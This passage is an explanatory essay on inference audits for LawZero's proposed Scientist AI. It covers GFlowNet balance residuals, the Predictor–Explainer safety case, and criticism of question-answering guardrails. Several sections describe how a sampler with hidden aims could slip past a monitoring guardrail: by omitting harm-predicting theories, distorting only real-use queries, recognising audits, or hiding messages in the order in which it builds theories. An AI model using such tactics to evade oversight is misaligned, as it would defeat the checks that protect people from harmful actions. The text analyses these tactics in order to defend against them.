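Several recent methods try to reduce this drift. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and Warne, 2026) gives more weight in training to simulations that resemble the real data. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) learns a model of the simulator's errors, which improved calibration on misspecified test problems. Mishra and colleagues add a consistency loss that can be computed on real datasets without known answers. With the correct likelihood and 32 such datasets, the network that had collapsed became almost exact, even on data further from the training simulations than any of the 32.

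The benefit is less certain when the likelihood is also learned. Mishra and colleagues still found considerable improvements, provided that the networks also kept training on simulated data. Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, tested the loss on a task closer to weighing theories, in which networks compare several models and some or all of them are wrong. The loss made the comparisons more accurate when the likelihoods were exact, even under severe misspecification, but the gains were limited and inconsistent when the likelihoods were learned.

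## What the check could detect in a Scientist AI

The consistency check matters most for a system whose safety depends on faithful inference, such as the proposed Scientist AI, which is designed to explain and predict without having goals of its own. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, is developing it as an alternative to AI agents. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. If the theories behind those estimates were distorted, the guardrail could approve actions it should block.

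### From a theory sampler to an Explainer

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides a Scientist AI into a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates causal theories, which it should sample from the posterior. The inference machine is a network that approximates the average of those theories' answers to a question. According to the paper, GFlowNet objectives are one way to train such networks, but researchers have tried these methods only on theories from narrow domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

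For safety reasons, the proposal calls for a training objective with a single solution. If several answers satisfied the objective equally well, a hidden goal could decide between them without raising the loss. A GFlowNet loss of exactly zero leaves only one distribution over theories, but real training does not reach zero. The proposal also predicts two systematic errors. The inference machine may have to estimate the likelihoods itself, and it will tend to underestimate them for theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. A balanced sampler would have the same bias. The world model may also miss good theories, like someone trying to find every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter. The proposal suggests giving the system all existing human theories so that it at least considers those.

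LawZero's later papers keep the division but change the names:

| Source | Proposes theories | Estimates probabilities | Role of GFlowNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | World model | Inference machine | One suggested training method |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | Generator | Estimator | None |
| *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* | Explainer | Predictor | Cited as related work only |

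*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the formal safety case by Bengio and colleagues, describes a Predictor that receives a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that y is true. Its training data present most texts as claims. If an author wrote that a drug is safe, the data record that the author wrote this, and the Predictor has to infer whether the drug is safe.

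The Explainer helps by proposing unobserved statements that might explain a query. During training, the Predictor estimates the probabilities of these statements, and the loss depends on those estimates, so it learns about facts that the data never state directly. When the system answers a question, the Predictor can also average over the possible truth values z of the proposed statements:

$$Q(y\mid x)\approx\sum_z Q(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

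The safety case sets requirements for the training loss without choosing a specific loss. The loss must be zero only when the Predictor matches the exact posterior. It also must not reward a Predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers, a requirement the paper calls consequence invariance.

None of the three papers proposes an audit based on balance residuals. Such an audit applies the mathematics in earlier sections, and it requires a sampler trained to draw theories in proportion to a known score. The world model in the 2025 proposal could be trained that way. The audit would work on the Explainer only if LawZero trained it toward such a target, because its role in the safety case is to produce relevant statements rather than samples from a posterior.

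### What the safety case assumes

The safety case is about Predictors that remain dangerous behind a guardrail. The guardrail estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, and the user gets no prediction. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, its use raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit.

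The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues sort randomly initialized Predictors into narrow bands by loss. R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R<sub>shell</sub> is at most one in a billion and C<sub>bad</sub> is at most 1,000, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

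The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R<sub>shell</sub> is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to wrongly approve 100 messages to each user. If each wrong approval independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

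But one mistake could cause all 10,000 approvals. If the system lacks the theory that explains how such conversations harm people, it may underestimate the risk every time. A related problem, according to the paper's appendix, is that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions where the network can change with little effect on its loss. The paper also excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. A missing theory can produce errors that look coordinated without any hidden goal, so it doesn't fit neatly under either uncoordinated mistakes or hidden goals.

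According to the paper, C<sub>bad</sub> should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. Neither factor can be computed in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many of them at a given loss, but a search that found none would not prove it.

Coverage matters here as it does for balance residuals. The safety case requires queries about harm to make up at least a share τ of the training weight. Since losses are never negative, the average loss on those queries is at most the overall loss divided by τ. If τ is 1%, it can be as much as 100 times the overall loss. The average loss on the harm queries can also be low even when a few of the answers are badly wrong.

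### How a sampler could depart from faithful inference

Despite these arguments, a trained sampler might have aims of its own. If it did, the residual would be the same for a deliberate distortion as for an accidental one of the same size and shape, because it depends only on the sampler's probabilities and the scores.

| Departure | When residuals show it |
|---|---|
| Favoring some theories | When the measured trajectories include both favored and other theories |
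| Omitting theories | When someone else supplies trajectories to them |
| Distorting only certain queries | When the audit includes those queries |
| Choosing among building orders | When engineers fixed the backward policy |
| Sharing a bias with the estimator | Never |

To see how these departures could affect a guardrail, suppose theories C and D in the running example predict that an action is harmful, while A and B predict that it is harmless. The estimator's posterior then gives a 40% chance of harm.

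A sampler that doubles A's weight draws the four theories with probabilities 0.57, 0.14, 0.21 and 0.07. The chance of harm falls to 29%, and the total variation distance (TV) from the estimator's posterior is 0.17. Dividing each theory's score by the sampler's probability gives 7 for A and 14 for each of the others, whereas the four ratios would be equal if the networks agreed. Any audit that draws A and one other theory will therefore detect the distortion.

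A small bias is harder to distinguish from ordinary training error. Suppose a sampler draws each approval-favoring theory 5% too often relative to the rest, while training error scatters the residuals with a standard deviation of 0.3. No single residual would stand out. But if an auditor averaged 1,000 residuals from each group, the averages would differ by about 0.05, more than three times the standard error of 0.013. This test works only if the auditor thinks of the right grouping and training error doesn't also differ between the groups.

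Omitting theories has a larger effect and is easier to hide. If the sampler almost never draws C or D, the estimated chance of harm drops from 40% to almost zero. As shown earlier, the check would detect the omission only on trajectories that lead to the missing theories.

A sampler that takes questions or datasets as input has a separate set of balance equations for each input. Passing the check on some inputs proves nothing about the others. If a sampler distorts one query in 1,000, an audit of 3,000 randomly chosen queries has a 5% chance of missing every distorted one. If it distorts only queries that look like real use, an audit of artificial test questions will miss them all.

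A network might also recognize an audit from something other than the question. LawZero's *Research* page describes experiments on language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, in which researchers switched off some internal activations or added random noise to them. The models could detect and locate these changes, often perfectly, and learn to tell the two kinds apart. Switching off activations (dropout) is a common training technique, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to recognize training.

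Auditors can reduce this problem by replaying real queries under their original conditions. If the sampler keeps no memory between queries, it cannot distinguish a replay from the original, and its forward probabilities will be the same. The safety case already requires the Predictor to be stateless in this sense. But auditors still need theories from outside the sampler to detect those it omits.

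A sampler with a learned backward policy can change the order in which it builds theories without changing its distribution over theories or its residuals. The solution is therefore unique for theories, which is a goal of the 2025 proposal, but not for the way the sampler constructs them. This is harmless if users see only finished theories, but the order could carry a message to another system that reads the steps. A causal graph with ten arrows can be built in 3,628,800 orders, so the choice of order could carry up to 21.8 bits, enough to spell a four-letter word. The check could detect a sampler that always used one order for such a graph if the backward policy were fixed and uniform. With the correct Z, the sampler would then have a residual of 15.1 on that graph.

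A bias that the sampler and estimator share cancels out of the residual. LawZero's design could introduce such a bias, because the Explainer influences which unobserved statements the Predictor learns about. The safety case limits this with a fixed rule that the Explainer must include "X is true" among its statements whenever the data record that someone claimed X. This protects only theories that people have already written down.

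### Does the generator need to be trusted?

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator can propose anything, because its proposals have no effect unless the estimator approves them. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but reliable verifier can use a powerful prover without trusting it, because the verifier rejects bad proofs no matter how many the prover submits.

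This argument works well for bad theories. If the estimator correctly gives a self-serving theory a low score, proposing it repeatedly doesn't make it more probable, as long as the system weights theories by their scores rather than by how often they come up. This also lets LawZero use a creative generator without first making that generator safe.

The comparison with proofs is weaker for omitted theories, because one valid proof is enough to establish a theorem, but a posterior depends on every theory with a substantial score. If the generator proposes only A and B, the estimator can score both perfectly and still estimate a 0% chance of harm when the correct figure is 40%. An untrusted generator is therefore safer when the system needs one good argument, such as a convincing reason to block an action, than when it needs to know that no such reason exists.

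The Predictor in the safety case might reveal that theories are missing, because it estimates posterior probabilities and not just likelihoods. If it assigns probabilities of 0.4 to A and 0.2 to B, the remaining 0.4 must belong to theories that the generator has not proposed. This works like an independent estimate of Z. But the Predictor has to assign the right probability to theories that have not been described to it, even though it learned about unobserved statements largely through the Explainer's suggestions.

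The generator can also influence an answer through true and relevant statements. Suppose the Predictor estimates the probability that a software update is harmful, and the guardrail blocks the update if that probability is above 5%.

| Statement the Explainer chooses | Probability that it is true | Harm if true | Harm if false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The update sends data to an outside server | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 15.7% |
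| An engineer has reviewed the update | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.8% |

The guardrail blocks the update in the first case and approves it in the second. A perfectly coherent Predictor would give the same average in both cases, because averaging over whether a statement is true can't change a probability. But the Explainer wouldn't improve a coherent Predictor's answers either. The Explainer is useful because a network's quick estimates are incoherent, and that incoherence also lets the Explainer's choice of statements change the result.

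The safety case partly addresses this problem by treating the combined output of the Predictor and Explainer as Q, so an Explainer's choices count as an error in Q if they lead to a harmful approval. The training loss is meant to penalize contradictions like the one in the table. This is stricter than requiring neutrality only from the estimator, but it helps only if training includes the queries where the contradictions occur. A simple extra precaution would be to calculate the risk with several sets of statements from different sources and act on the highest estimate, though this would also block more harmless actions.

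Even the estimator's judgment may be hard to guarantee. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses general results about filters to argue that a separate judge may miss some dangerous outputs, even if it is more powerful than the system it checks.

### Criticism and LawZero's replies

Other critics question whether a system that only answers questions is harmless. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats a 2012 objection that isolating a misaligned question-answering system gives little protection. Bengio and colleagues reply that earlier work was about how to contain a superintelligence if one already existed, whereas they want to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences at all.

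A harder problem is that publishing a prediction can change the probability of the event. Suppose customers stay calm if the system publishes a 5% chance that their bank will fail, and the chance is then 5%. If it publishes 90%, they withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once published. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that a predictor scored on actual outcomes could lower its loss by choosing among such self-fulfilling answers. The paper proposes returning a set of answers instead of choosing one.

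LawZero's solution is to treat publication as an intervention. The Predictor estimates what would happen if the system published a given number q, and a forecast is consistent if

$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\ \text{the system publishes } q\big)$$

If several values satisfy this, separate code chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. Training never uses the actual consequences of publishing. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that answering such hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem. A balance check can't help with the choice, because the 5% and 90% forecasts can both follow from the same posterior over theories.

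*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that a question-answering system in a persistent world is still an agent, whose actions are its text outputs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* largely accepts this description but claims that such a system becomes dangerous only if it also has goals. Its design therefore removes the rewards for real-world outcomes and the memory between queries that could sustain those goals.

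The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the answers themselves could lead to dangerous agents. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that includes building such an agent. LawZero's guardrail is supposed to withhold such answers, but whether it does again depends on whether the system considers the theories under which the plan is dangerous.

The same post argues that a system can't learn causes without acting on the world. The earlier example of X and Y showed that this is partly right, but a system can learn from experiments that people carry out, as DAG-GFlowNet did with the protein measurements. The 2025 proposal has humans perform the experiments and suggests training another GFlowNet to propose them, favoring those expected to most reduce uncertainty about the theories.

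That would add a second sampler to audit. It would also make omissions more serious, because the system calculates an experiment's value from the theories it already has. If the world model has dropped the theory that a drug causes nausea only above 50 mg, the system will assign a lower value to testing higher doses and may never collect the data that could restore the theory.

The forum post also predicts that a system restricted in this way will fall behind agents that explore freely. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that companies want agents and said he could have explained better how his work relates to them. In the short term, he wants to use non-agentic predictors to improve the monitors that companies already place around untrusted agents. The 2025 proposal would build these early guardrails by fine-tuning existing language models. But the safety case assumes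 the Predictor starts from random parameters, so its argument that dangerous Predictors are rare at the start of training doesn't apply to a model that may already have learned goals from human text.

LawZero's safety case covers hidden goals in the Predictor but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built around the Predictor, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding different kinds of controls that are at least partly independent of the Predictor. That independence matters most for biases that a sampler and estimator share.
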